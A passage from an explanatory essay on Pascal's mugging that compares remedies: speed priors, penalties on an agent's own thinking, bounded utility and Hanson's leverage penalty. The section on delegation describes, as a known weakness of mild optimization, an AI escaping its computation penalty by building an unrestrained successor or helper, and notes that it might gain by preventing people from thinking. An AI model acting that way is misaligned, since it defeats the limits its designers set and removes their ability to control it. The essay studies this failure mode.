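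Schmidhuber accepts that his prior conflicts with standard quantum theory and treats the conflict as a prediction. In his Serious Science lecture, he says that certain machines for simulating quantum systems may work nicely, but that large-scale universal quantum computers, the kind that could break codes, will not work well. His reason is that they would use too many computational resources in "interfering parallel universes".

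Schmidhuber (2002) assumes that a computational process generates the physical world, and therefore also predicts that apparently random events, such as the decay of a nucleus, come from a fast pseudo-random generator that nobody has yet identified. If a 1,000-bit generator reproduced a million random-looking bits from a record of decays, it would score about 999,000 bits better than true randomness, minus a small penalty for its runtime. Until someone finds such a generator, assuming that one exists does not improve predictions of the next decay.

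Experiments have begun to test the prediction about quantum computers. In random circuit sampling, a quantum processor applies a random series of operations to its particles and outputs strings of bits, whose probabilities depend on those operations. Quantum Frontiers' *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* examines whether such experiments solve the task correctly, whether their advantage over classical computers grows with size, and whether they beat the best classical attempt in practice. It argues that they do demonstrate a quantum advantage. This is evidence against a world that switches to approximations that take less computation at about the size tested. But at 100 particles the penalty is only about 100 bits, so these experiments do not show whether the agent could accept quantum mechanics at every scale.

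### Changing the computer or the exponent

The runtime is exponential because the prior measures it on a classical computer. Catt and Hutter (2020), in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, describe the alternative, a quantum Turing machine. It resembles a computer that makes random choices, except that its possible paths have complex amplitudes instead of probabilities, and the squares of the amplitudes' absolute values add up to 1. A speed prior could count steps on such a machine instead.

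A quantum computer can simulate most physical systems in a number of steps that grows only as a modest power of their size. If simulating the visible universe takes 10²⁰⁰ steps, the penalty is about 664 bits, which the eyes transmit in less than a thousandth of a second. This removes most of the conflict with quantum mechanics, but only because the designer chose a computer to match known physics. A designer in 1900 would have chosen a classical one. Switching between universal computers can change runtime exponentially, although it changes program length by at most a constant.

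Catt and Hutter's own algorithms use a quantum computer to calculate the classical speed prior faster, without changing which hypotheses it favours. One gives a quadratic speedup. Another gives an exponential speedup with a cruder approximation, but the probabilities are often so small that the error may exceed the result.

A quantum prior also needs a rule for counting people. A quantum computer with 400 two-state particles can quickly create a superposition of 2⁴⁰⁰ (about 10¹²⁰) branches and simulate a different death in each, using little more computation than simulating one death takes. If the agent counts every branch as a full death, the stakes again grow exponentially with runtime. Weighting each branch by the squared magnitude of its amplitude brings the total back to one death. Wei Dai argued in the discussion of *Pascal's Mugging* that anyone who believes in the many-worlds interpretation,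 on which all branches are real, already has to weight their future selves this way.

Someone who prefers a classical computer might instead adjust how quickly the penalty rises. Suppose the penalty divides a program's weight by tᵃ, where t is the runtime and a is positive. A threat against N people then contributes about N^(1−a) expected deaths, so a must be at least 1 to stop the mugger. But the penalty on a quantum universe is a × 10⁸⁰ bits. For a lifetime of evidence to overcome it, a would have to be around 10⁻⁶⁵, which would leave the weight of a googol-step program almost unchanged.

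Penalties that rise more slowly than any power of runtime fail for the same reason. Dividing a hypothesis's probability by the logarithm of its runtime would penalize the quantum universe by only about 266 bits, but it would reduce the probability of a threat against a googolplex of people by a factor of only about 3.3 googols. Every penalty of this form that cancels stakes proportional to runtime also makes a universe with exponential runtime too improbable to believe in.

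If an agent does come to accept a world that takes a lot of computation to run, the penalty protects it less. The expected deaths from a story with k extra bits are at most 2^(−k) × T, where T is the runtime of the ordinary world, so the limit rises with T. If T is 10²⁰⁰, the limit is about 4 × 10⁷⁹ for a story with 400 extra bits and almost zero for one with 700. If T is 2 to the power of 10⁸⁰, the agent can't dismiss every threat unless the story has 10⁸⁰ extra bits. A classical speed prior therefore either prevents the agent from believing in a fully quantum universe or, if the agent comes to believe in one anyway, leaves it open to extreme threats.

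### Payoffs that cost no computation

A runtime penalty does not limit stakes that take no computation. In the discussion of *Pascal's Mugging*, Nick Tarleton proposed stating the threat in units of disutility instead of deaths, and another reader asked what such a unit is and how there could be so many of them. The question is reasonable, because a mugger cannot create more disutility than some possible outcome has. If an agent gives each step of a life only limited value, a vast amount of disutility still requires a vast computation.

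Other utility functions assign vast values to outcomes that are quick to compute. Suppose an agent reads a short message on a screen as a number in up-arrow notation and takes that number as its utility. For simplicity, assume that a message of m characters requires a program of 8m bits that runs for m steps. A fixed overhead would lower every entry in the last column below by the same factor.

| Message | Program length | Runtime | Utility | Weight × utility |
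|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 bits | 1 step | 9 | 0.035 |
| 9↑9 | 24 bits | 3 steps | 387,420,489 | 7.7 |
| 9↑↑9 | 32 bits | 4 steps | A tower of nine nines | Too large to write out |

Each added arrow takes eight more bits and one more step, and it makes the utility incomparably larger than in the line before. The terms never shrink towards zero, so the expected utility does not converge. The speed prior's convergence depends on a fixed limit on utility per step of runtime. The second message is already worth about 129 million units per step, and further down the list the figure exceeds any fixed limit.

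The number is large only in the agent's interpretation, so the world that displays the message does not have to count up to it. The agent does not have to count either, because it can tell from the arrows alone that 9↑↑↑9 exceeds 9↑↑9. The size of the number therefore does not increase a penalty on the hypothesis's runtime.

The same failure occurs whenever an agent can receive perceptions whose utilities grow faster than their runtime multiplied by 2 to the power of their program length. One could count the steps needed to write out the utility one unit at a time as part of the hypothesis's runtime, but this would make the hypothesis less probable just because its utility is high, whatever physical process it describes. Forbidding utility functions that outgrow runtime would restore convergence, but it would do so by limiting what the agent values, which the runtime penalty was supposed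 to make unnecessary.

### Changing beliefs to change decisions

Even a penalty without these faults would raise the question of whether an agent may adjust its beliefs because of what they would make it do. The usual view is that probabilities should track what is true and that only utilities express what the agent wants. Yudkowsky gives the example of the physicists who had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. He argues that the number of people ignition would kill gave them no reason to think it improbable, so they could not skip the calculation.

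A runtime penalty gives the right answer in that case because it penalizes computation and not deaths directly, and a fire adds hardly any computation. But if the only reason to adopt the penalty is that it stops the mugger, the agent still has no reason to think its new probabilities are more accurate.

The forum essay *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends changing the prior so that an agent is extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. The essay treats refusing to pay as obviously not irrational and, given results such as Beckstead and Thomas's, presents dogmatism as the most promising way to justify the refusal. It concedes that an agent with such a prior could still take some long shots, and that evidence could overcome the prior.

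Gwern's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* separates a flaw in how the agent forms beliefs from the question of how to treat improbable events with high payoffs. Gwern proposes a prior that falls in proportion to the payoff. Replacing the Solomonoff prior with this one improves the agent's beliefs if the Solomonoff prior overrates the mugger's story. But if the Solomonoff prior is accurate and the agent's mistake is in how it acts on small probabilities, the new prior hides that mistake by making the agent misjudge the world.

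An intuition about what to do can be a clue that one's stated probabilities are wrong. Yudkowsky writes that it does not feel to him as though 3↑↑↑↑3 lives are at stake, even with a tiny probability, and asks by what standard he judges the Solomonoff prior's answer wrong. Perhaps his intuition reflects a better estimate than the formal prior gives. But the way to test a proposed correction is to check its predictions about other things, which for the runtime penalty include quantum computers, radioactive decay and distant galaxies. If those predictions turned out to be right, an agent should adopt the penalty even if it never expected to meet a mugger, but if they are wrong, the penalty protects the agent only by giving it false beliefs about physics.

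Dai suggested leaving the probabilities alone and changing what the agent cares about. Each person's value would fall with the number of bits needed to specify that person, including the laws of their universe and their location in it. The agent could then believe whatever the evidence supports, while no program could contain enough people to outweigh its small prior. Yudkowsky doubted that this made moral sense and asked whether his life would become more valuable if he put a huge arrow in orbit pointing at him, so that a very simple program could find him. Dai agreed that this was a serious problem, but replied that the arrow would raise the value of everyone near him by almost the same factor.

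## Charging the agent for its own thinking

A speed prior makes an agent doubt any world that takes a lot of computation to run. Penalizing the agent for the time or memory it uses in deciding leaves its prior unchanged. The agent can accept quantum mechanics on the same evidence as anyone else, but it has to judge how much thought each question deserves. The hope is that it won't find remote possibilities worth thinking about.

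### The net value of a computation

Thinking costs come from the study of metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968, when Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they should improve a decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later gave it the form that Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, use:

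net value of a computation = expected improvement in the decision − thinking cost.

The improvement from a computation includes whatever the agent gains by thinking in the best way afterwards, and the penalty includes those further steps. When no computation has a positive net value, the agent stops and takes the best action it has found.

Suppose an investor can buy a bond worth 1 for certain, or a stock worth 3 with probability 2/3 and −4 otherwise. The stock has an expected utility of 2/3, so without further thought the investor buys the bond. An analysis that revealed the stock's true value would raise the expected utility to (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 1 = 7/3, an improvement of 4/3. The investor should do the analysis if it costs 1 but not if it costs 2.

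The method works well in games. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) reports that their Othello program soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions.

A penalty on computation can also limit what an agent pursues. *Mild optimization*, a page on the LessWrong forum's wiki, describes an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. It may go to extreme lengths to raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. If the computation needed to find a better plan carries a penalty of 0.001, the gain of 0.0009 is too small to make up for it, so the AI paints one car pink and stops.

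Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, works out such a stopping point for a machine that sells tickets with random values between 0 and 1. The player can buy any number of tickets but can cash in only the best one. If the best so far is worth b, another ticket improves it by (1 − b)²/2 on average. If each ticket costs c, the player should stop once b exceeds 1 − √(2c), which is 0.8 when c is 0.02. If the tickets represent plans, the agent settles for a good plan while still maximising expected utility.

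Hay and colleagues prove a more general limit. If each computation carries a penalty of c, the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most V/c, where V is the value of perfect information (the improvement from knowing every option's true utility). When utilities lie between 0 and 1, a penalty of 0.001 therefore limits the agent to at most 1,000 computations on average. A single run can take longer if the results keep cancelling out.

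Both limits depend on utility having a ceiling. If the tickets instead pay out units of utility like the St. Petersburg game, one more ticket always brings an infinite expected improvement, because the larger prizes still add up without limit however good the agent's best ticket is. The agent keeps buying at any finite price and never cashes in. A commenter on *Pascal’s Mugging* similarly concluded that an AI that had to examine every equally complex hypothesis before acting would be too much of "a brick" to do any damage.

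### Choosing a program instead of an action

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, build thinking costs into decision theory by having the agent choose a program, which then chooses the action. Each program has a complexity on each input. This can stand for its running time, its memory use, its size or even the difficulty of finding it. The expected utility of a program M is

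Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, M(s, t), C(M, s, t)),

where s is the state of the world, t is the input, M(s, t) is the action the program outputs and C(M, s, t) is its complexity. The cost doesn't have to be a simple subtraction, because the utility function u can combine it with the outcome in any way.

In their main example, the agent sees a number below 2⁴⁰ and must decide whether it is prime. A correct answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1, but 10 is deducted if the agent's program takes more than 2²⁰ steps, so a late correct answer is worth 0. If the agent trusts a program to answer correctly but is unsure how long it will take, running it is worth 10p, where p is the probability that it finishes in time. The agent should therefore run the program if p is above 1/10 and pass otherwise. If the number is drawn at random, the agent can answer "not prime" without any test and do nearly as well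 as with a correct program that is sure to finish in time, since only about 1 in 27 numbers in that range is prime.

The agent needs probabilities for facts that a perfect reasoner would know, such as whether a particular number is prime. Halpern and Pass therefore allow states in which a composite number counts as prime. They acknowledge that estimating a program's running time or accuracy also takes computation, which their model does not charge for.

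Charging for those estimates leads to a regress, because the agent then has to decide how long to spend on them, and how long to spend on that decision. Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* treats this regress as a general problem for theories that include cognitive limits. In practice, an agent can stop the regress with a fixed rule about when to think, but that rule is then based on something other than expected utility.

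### What the charge does to a mugging

Bostrom's Pascal sees a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of gaining 10¹⁸ happy days by handing over a wallet worth one happy day. Suppose he will refuse unless a calculation changes his mind. His expected gain, after subtracting the wallet, is 99 happy days, so a computation penalty would have to exceed 99 happy days to make the calculation not worth doing. If the mugger promises 10³⁰ days at the same odds, the penalty would have to be about 10¹⁴ days. A rough guess that the stakes are huge is enough to justify the calculation, even before Pascal knows the answer.

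A computation penalty high enough to stop Pascal from evaluating the mugger's offer, which takes one line of arithmetic, would also stop nearly all his other thinking. Comparing two insurance policies, for example, takes many more steps and much less depends on it, so any penalty that rises with the number of steps will stop him from comparing policies long before it stops him from considering the mugging.

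The charge could instead be a share of whatever is at stake. *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011) notes that treating time as a separate cost requires certain assumptions, so an agent could reasonably not treat it that way. But if each step of a calculation took a millionth of the stakes, 100 steps would take only a ten-thousandth, whether the stakes were a wallet or 3↑↑↑↑3 lives.

A computation penalty can even make Pascal easier to rob. Once he has multiplied the promised payoff by its probability, he intends to hand over his wallet. Checking the mugger's story would almost certainly expose a lie, but it would save him only the wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. If the penalty for checking is greater than that, he hands over the wallet without checking.

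In Halpern and Pass's model, Pascal could choose a program that refuses every mugger without any calculation, or one that pays every mugger and runs just as quickly. Both programs carry the same computation penalty, so Pascal compares them by their stakes alone, which favour paying.

A computation penalty does not make expected utilities converge either. De Blanc's theorems depend on the agent's prior and the utilities of outcomes, and the penalty changes neither. Subtracting a finite penalty from an infinite or undefined sum leaves it infinite or undefined. The agent can get a finite sum only by leaving out some hypotheses.

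### Fixing the time in advance

An agent can also leave hypotheses out by limiting its thinking instead of charging for it. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) traces charges to the economist Ariel Rubinstein and limits to the game theorist Abraham Neyman. If the stakes are high enough, an agent that is charged for thinking will do the extra thinking anyway, while a limit prevents it whatever the stakes.

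Mitchell Porter proposed a limit of this kind in the discussion of *Pascal's Mugging*. He suggested that an agent with no rational way to assign probabilities to "matrix scenarios", in which our world is a simulation, should decide directly how much time to spend thinking about them. He called this allocation of time a "Chalmers prior", after the philosopher David Chalmers, whom he remembered putting the odds that we are in a matrix at about 10%. He argued that the agent has limited resources and could spend apparently endless time on such scenarios. Someone replied that processing time is critical to bounded rationality but doubted that the idea solved this particular problem.

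There is good reason to doubt that a computation budget would stop the mugging, because the mugger's offer takes so little time to evaluate. If an agent spends an hour on a decision and reserves 10% of it for simulation scenarios, it has six minutes, which is enough to evaluate the offer many times over. A budget of zero would protect the agent, but then it could not respond even if the mugger proved his powers by tearing open the sky. A budget mainly keeps an agent from spending its whole life on the question.

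The agent can read the size of the mugger's threat from the up-arrows alone. A limit on computing steps would help more if the agent had to simulate a world to learn its value. With a billion steps, for example, it could run the five-rule busy beaver machine to the end but not the six-rule champion.

### Which hypotheses come first

With a hard limit on computation, the agent's choice can depend on the order in which it examines hypotheses. Suppose Pascal has time for only two. He first considers that the mugger is lying, which makes paying worth −1 happy day. If he next considers that the mugger is honest, he adds 100 days and pays. But he might instead consider a rival magician who punishes anyone who pays muggers. If he gives this a probability of one in 10¹⁷ and the punishment would take away 10²⁰ happy days, he subtracts 1,000 days and refuses. He would also refuse if he had time for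 all three, but a fourth could change his mind again. Pascal's decision may therefore change whenever he gets a faster computer, even if he learns nothing new about the mugger.

Other people can influence the order in which an agent considers possibilities. When a commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* argued that refusing might save the victims, Yudkowsky replied that a bounded reasoner cannot consider every computation, but could reasonably consider that one because the commenter just had. In the same way, a mugger who speaks first can get the agent to consider his threat before other possibilities.

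In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, a safe contains a secret worth $1 million, and its combination has 40 binary digits. An agent that can try only 2²⁰ combinations has about one chance in a million of opening it, so the attempt is worth about 95 cents. If someone reveals the first 20 digits, only 2²⁰ combinations remain. The agent can try them all, so the attempt is now worth $1 million, even though the digits contain no information about the secret.

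A mugger likewise shortens a search. An agent trying 400-bit stories at random might need around 10¹²⁰ attempts to find a particular one, so a limit on thinking would almost certainly keep it from ever considering that story. The mugger tells the agent the story in one sentence. Limits on thinking therefore protect an agent better from far-fetched ideas it would have to find itself than from those it hears from others.

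Penalizing an agent for gathering evidence also makes its conclusions depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. Halpern and Pass describe an agent that has to guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1. It reads a series of signals, each equally likely to be correct, and incurs a small penalty for each one it reads. Suppose signals are correct with probability 2/3, a correct guess is worth 1 and the penalty is 0.01 per signal. To maximize its expected payoff, the agent should stop once one answer leads by four signals, when it is 94% sure. If the series begins with four 1s and continues with twenty 0s, the agent stops after the fourth signal and guesses 1, even though the complete series favours 0 by 65,536 to 1.

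Two agents with slightly different initial opinions can thus read the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. A computation penalty doesn't change the agent's prior, but it does affect its final beliefs. Stopping early is reasonable when a mistake would do little harm compared with the penalty for reading on. It is more worrying when the agent is deciding whether a danger to billions of people is real and the early evidence is reassuring.

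### Handing the thinking to someone else

An agent can avoid a charge on its own thinking by having something else think for it. *Mild optimization* warns that an advanced AI might build a second AI to do a task because that takes less effort, and that the second AI might pursue the task without restraint. The page says this should not count as a mild solution. A commenter on Kinniment's post raises the same objection, arguing that an agent that wants to think efficiently has no reason to want its successors to do the same, and might build a copy of itself without the charge.

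In Halpern and Pass's model, an agent can gain by delegating computation, because it is charged only for running its own program. The agent can talk to an informant before it acts. In one example, it gets 100 for guessing a number between 1 and 100. A blind guess is worth 1 on average, but seven yes-or-no answers identify the number and raise the value to 100, so the conversation is worth 99. In another version, the informant reveals the number only if the agent can factor the product of two large primes. If the charge for factoring exceeds what the agent could gain, the conversation is worth nothing. If the agent could use an uncharged machine to do the factoring, the conversation would be worth 99 again.

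Kinniment agrees that a designer probably couldn't specify a penalty on thinking without loopholes, but argues that even a flawed one may offer some protection. Until the agent delegates something, the penalty still applies to its own thinking, so it tends to take the first plan that is good enough. In the ticket example with a penalty of 0.02, one plan in five passes the threshold of 0.8. If one plan in a thousand involves delegating the work, the agent has only about a 0.5% chance of finding one of those before it finds an acceptable ordinary plan. With a much lower penalty and a threshold of 0.99, the chance would be about 9%.

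This protection fails if the agent knows how much it could gain by delegating. If the penalty is 0.02 per plan and the next plan has a one in a thousand chance of revealing a way to delegate, looking at that plan is worthwhile when delegating would gain more than 20 units of utility. Kinniment's example limits utility to 1, but an agent with unbounded utility could expect to gain far more than 20.

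Kinniment also points out that if the chance of delegating stays the same at every step, the agent will almost certainly delegate eventually. At 0.5% per decision, it is more likely than not to delegate within 140 decisions. If it escapes the penalty completely, it goes back to maximising without restraint. A partial escape lowers the penalty on further thinking and makes further escapes more likely, so the change could be sudden.

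One remedy is to charge the agent for its helpers' thinking too. Kinniment considers this hard to specify, because the charge would have to cover successors and delegated work but not all future human thought. If it covered human thought, the agent would gain by preventing people from thinking.

Penalizing elapsed time would avoid having to decide whose thinking counts, although a helper with a million processors could still do a great deal in an hour. If utility ranges from 0 to 100 and each hour subtracts 1, no plan that takes more than 100 hours can gain enough utility to offset the penalty. If utility has no upper limit, a large enough payoff can outweigh the penalty for any number of hours.

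## Bounded utility and the leverage penalty as alternatives

Discount rates and computation penalties work much better on an agent whose utility is already bounded, so one alternative is to bound utility directly. A bounded utility function gives every outcome a utility between −B and B, for some finite B. Every expected utility then lies in the same range, whatever the agent's prior, so expected utilities always converge. The objections to this approach concern the agent's choices, since bounding utility leaves its beliefs unchanged and the agent can still learn any surprising truth that the evidence supports.

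A bounded utility function can keep rising without ever reaching its bound. For example, if n is the number of happy lives and s is a positive constant, the utility n/(n + s) rises with every extra life but stays below 1. With s = 10 billion, the first 10 billion lives raise utility to 1/2 and the next 10 billion raise it to 2/3.

### McGee's Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look favourable to an agent but together guarantee a loss. The philosopher Vann McGee argued in 1999 that anyone with unbounded utility is open to one. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, retell the argument with Bill Gates, who values every dollar equally, and a stranger named Ivan. Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and he offers an endless series of bets on when that happens:

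| Bet | Bill loses | Bill wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $9 if it first comes on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $21 if it first comes on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | $45 if it first comes on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

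Bill takes all the bets. If tails first comes on toss 3, he wins $21 on the third bet, loses $22 on the fourth, and the others are void. Each loss is a dollar more than the prize from the bet before, so he loses a dollar overall whatever the coin does.

A ceiling on utility stops Ivan from continuing the series. From the second bet on, Bill is half as likely to win as to lose, so he accepts only if the prize is more than twice the loss. To guarantee that Bill loses overall, Ivan has to make each loss larger than the previous prize, so the stakes more than double each time. If Bill's utility cannot rise by more than 1,000, Ivan has to stop after the eighth bet, which pays $765. Those eight bets together are worth almost $2 in expectation, so Bill is right to take them.

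Arntzenius and his co-authors call a ban on unbounded utility a "craven line of retreat", acceptable only as a last resort. They argue that Dutch books have no force when they require infinitely many bets, and that endless sequences of choices cause trouble even without gambling. In one of their puzzles, God offers Donald Trump two days in Heaven for each day he first spends in Hell. Trump spends eternity in Hell because he accepts a new deal every evening.

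Yudkowsky makes a similar reply in *Trust in Bayes*. The first N of Ivan's bets have a positive expected value for every finite N, and only the infinite set loses. No number of bets is best, just as no whole number is largest, so an agent could take the first 3↑↑↑3 and stop. This answers the charge of incoherence, but the agent still pursues an extreme payoff. After N bets, all the expected profit comes from a single prize of about 3 × 2ᴺ dollars, which Bill has one chance in 2ᴺ of winning, so if he takes 3↑↑↑3 bets, he will almost certainly lose a dollar.

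McGee conceded that mortals never face infinitely many bets, but said he would be surprised if rationality depended on that. Alice Blair quotes this passage in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (2025), a forum post arguing for bounded utility, and finds it more poetic than satisfying.

Bounded utility doesn't remove every problem with endless choices either. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent whose utility can never exceed 1 may swap a utility of 0.5 today for 0.75 tomorrow, then 0.75 for 0.875 the day after, and so on forever without collecting anything. Similarly, Wyeth and Hutter's agent can always gain by waiting to press its button. A time discount gives both agents a reason to stop waiting.

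### What a ceiling does to other choices

Putting a ceiling on an agent's utility can change its choices between gambles even if all outcomes stay in the same order. A commenter on *Pascal’s Mugging* observed that replacing a utility f with f/(f + 1) preserves this order and keeps every utility below 1. But if f is 1 for one outcome and 3 for another, the original agent prefers a 50% chance of the second to the first for certain, since 1.5 is more than 1. After the replacement, the sure outcome is worth 0.5 and the gamble only 0.375, so the agent prefers the sure outcome.

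Yudkowsky's main complaint is about how bounding an agent's utility changes its preferences. At some point, he writes, a bounded agent will prefer a 50% chance of a decillion (10³³) units of fun to a 49.99% chance of 3↑↑↑3 units. This is the timidity that Beckstead and Thomas describe, and Yudkowsky finds it stupid. He argues that if an agent's makers think more fun is always proportionally better, capping the agent's utility means "implementing the wrong morality".

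Blair replies that human values may really be bounded. When Blair imagines a utopia, further improvements seem to approach an optimum, whereas an agent that values only paper clips could always add more. A critic of the post predicted "utility death", in which an agent near its maximum utility cares less and less about anything new. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes an extreme version in which an immortal agent reaches a hard limit on its utility after a million years, stops moving and starves.

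A smooth curve prevents the starvation, because one more happy life always adds some utility. It also need not make the agent listless. An agent chooses by comparing its options, so shrinking all the differences between them by the same factor doesn't change its choices. Most curves, however, shrink some differences more than others, which leads to what one of Blair's commenters calls the Egyptology objection.

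Suppose an agent has the utility function n/(n + s), where n is the number of happy lives that have ever been lived and s is 10 billion. It can either add one billion happy lives for certain or take a 50% chance of adding 2.1 billion. It prefers the sure option if fewer than 11 billion happy people have already lived, and the gamble if more have. The agent would therefore have to study ancient populations before making a decision that cannot affect them. The function 1 − e^(−n/s) avoids this problem because earlier lives reduce the utility of all later gains by the same factor. However, it is unbounded below if suffering can make n negative.

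A ceiling can also make the agent choose against the interests of everyone it is trying to help. A talk at the Australian National University showed that bounded utility conflicts with the ex ante Pareto principle if the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it gives every person better prospects. Suppose 10 billion people can each have a wellbeing of 1 for certain, or a single coin flip can give them all either 2.1 or 0. The flip offers each person 1.05 on average, but an agent that applies the same curve to the total values the sure option at 0.5 and the flip at about 0.34.

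### Muggings that survive a high ceiling

An agent with bounded utility still pays the mugger if the probability that he keeps his promise, multiplied by the most utility the agent could gain, exceeds the price. To refuse, Bostrom's Pascal therefore needs a utility ceiling below 10¹⁶ happy days. Ten billion people living 30,000 happy days each would reach that total in about 33 generations. If Pascal cared about everyone, a hard ceiling low enough to make him refuse would also make him indifferent to all later generations.

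*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, another forum post from October 2025, examines the threshold each remedy sets and finds no clear level for bounded utility. Blair would put the limit somewhat above what humanity could achieve if advanced AI turns out well. Suppose that means 10⁸⁰ centuries of happy life, roughly one for each atom in the visible universe. An agent with that limit would give up a happy day for any chance of reaching it better than about 3 in 10⁸⁵, which corresponds to 281 bits of program length. It can therefore refuse an unsupported story that takes 400 extra bits, even if the story involves 3↑↑↑↑3 people. But 120 bits of evidence for the story would lead the agent to act on it at a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁴.

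With a much higher utility ceiling, the agent might still ignore the mugger, but extreme payoffs would continue to influence its decisions. It would ignore the mugger because it had better long shots to pursue, such as the chance that physics allows unlimited computation.

One commenter on the October post proposed limiting the range of utilities according to the number of bits of evidence the agent has received. A person who takes in 2.5 × 10¹⁵ bits over a lifetime could then have utilities up to 2 to the power of that number. Expected utilities would converge, but a mugger could still promise a payoff large enough to outweigh the improbability of his 400-bit story.

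Utility needs a lower bound as much as an upper one. Another commenter suggested the Kelly rule, which sets the share of wealth a gambler should stake on a repeated bet. If the chance of winning is p, that share is never more than p, however large the prize. Following the rule is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. A third commenter imagined a mugger who demands 90% of the victim's wealth and otherwise threatens to take all but a googolplexth of it. Paying lowers the logarithm by 2.3. If the threat has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being carried out, refusing lowers the expected logarithm by about 2 × 10⁸⁸, so a victim who follows the rule pays.

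A powerful mugger might also rewrite the agent's preferences. The October post describes a bounded paper-clip maximiser that also cares whether its future self gets what it wants. A hacker could turn it into an unbounded staple maximiser and then supply or withhold any number of staples. The designer can prevent this by applying the bound to the agent's total utility, including what it gets from its future self's satisfaction. The post calls it counterintuitive to place a limit on experiences that will have unlimited value to whoever is having them.

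### Why few agents can control many others

One of Blair's commenters preferred to keep utility unbounded and change the prior. If each planet is worth 1 and the universe has exactly n planets with probability 2⁻ⁿ, utility has no ceiling but its expected value is only 2. Someone objected that this requires a strange prior that penalises large things just for being large. The leverage penalty, which goes back to the economist Robin Hanson, is better justified because it applies to the agent's influence, not to the size of the world.

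Hanson suggested in the 2007 discussion that what a random person claims to be able to do is probably only weakly connected to whether vast numbers of people get hurt. Yudkowsky then explained this by noting that 3↑↑↑↑3 people cannot all have sole control over one another's existence. *Pascal's Muggle* makes the argument precise. Suppose each person's fate is decided on at most 10 occasions, and at most 10 people share responsibility for each. Among N people, there are at most 100N cases of one person deciding another's fate. Someone who controls the fates of X people accounts for X of these cases, so at most 100N/X people can have that much control. The chance that a random person is one of them is at most 100/X.

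If the agent starts from this probability, the expected number of lives saved is at most 100, whatever number the mugger names. But saving even one expected life for five dollars would be a bargain. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, a victim who gives the promise a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3 declines to pay five dollars for one expected life, then haggles the mugger down to a penny for a five-hundredth of the lives. The sum of expected utilities would not converge either, because promises to save X people, X + 1 people and so on would each add about the same amount.

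Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for program length. A story of ℓ bits in which the agent controls X people gets a weight of about 2^(−ℓ)/X, so it contributes about 2^(−ℓ) expected lives. The sum of these contributions is finite, as it is under a runtime penalty, as long as no single person can have unlimited value.

Unlike a runtime penalty, the leverage penalty gives the agent no reason to doubt distant galaxies or quantum mechanics, since a universe can be enormous without depending on the agent. The agent also still takes real dangers seriously. Gwern objects that the agent would have to start by giving humanity perhaps one chance in a trillion of affecting global warming, because trillions of future people may feel the results, but 40 bits of evidence are enough to overcome that prior.

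Yudkowsky considers a larger case in which the galaxies within reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and their fate depends on the 100 billion or so humans who have ever lived. The prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10⁻⁶⁸, so overcoming it takes about 226 bits of evidence. Looking around an ordinary room should provide that much, as long as such rooms are not common in simulations. Believing that one is among 10,000 people who make a decisive contribution takes another 23 bits.

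The counting argument requires a finite population. If there are infinitely many people, each of them can control a separate group of X others, and nobody's position is unusual. Gwern objects that a theory of rationality should not depend on what cosmologists currently believe. Yudkowsky suspects that infinity may be the source of the problem.

### A hole in the sky

The title *Pascal's Muggle* refers to the non-magical people in the Harry Potter books, who fail to notice magic in front of them. Its main character refuses to pay even after a hole opens in the sky, arguing that his neurons more likely rearranged themselves by chance and produced a hallucination. Hanson's reasoning gives him another reason for doubt, because if a googolplex people exist, a great many of them will hallucinate this scene and almost none will really be in a position to save the rest.

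The same reasoning makes the case of the colleague's dark-energy equations less severe. Under the counting argument, the equations can be true and humanity can have a googolplex of descendants, but the agent cannot believe that it lives on the early Earth on which they all depend. It would have to conclude that it is probably one of the descendants, hallucinating an office at a physics institute. For a scientist, that is hardly better than having to reject the equations.

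Yudkowsky's partial reply is that the victim can act on the evidence without believing the mugger. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. The probability of saving 3↑↑↑3 people then rises from 1/3↑↑↑3 to a billion times that, so paying saves a billion lives in expectation. The victim hands over the five dollars, and he would value the deal the same if the mugger had named 3↑↑4 or 3↑↑↑4 people. Yudkowsky finds this less stupid than refusing, but he is nervous that the victim pays while still certain the mugger is lying.

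Yudkowsky says that if he had a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then saw evidence of ten billion to one, he would question the prior instead of simply updating to 10⁻⁹⁰, because such evidence suggests that he miscalculated it. The mugger replies that no brain could receive evidence stronger than about 10 to the power of 10²⁶ to one in a century, so anyone whom the hole would convince must already give the story a probability of at least one in that number. Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3, that probability is enough to justify paying now. Yudkowsky still refuses, and admits that his probabilities are inconsistent. He argues that nobody with limited computing power can work out everything their beliefs imply, so only actual evidence, and not an imagined hole, should prompt the revision. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* doubts that such a revision is principled, because the evidence could still be a hallucination.

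### Pigs and giant minds

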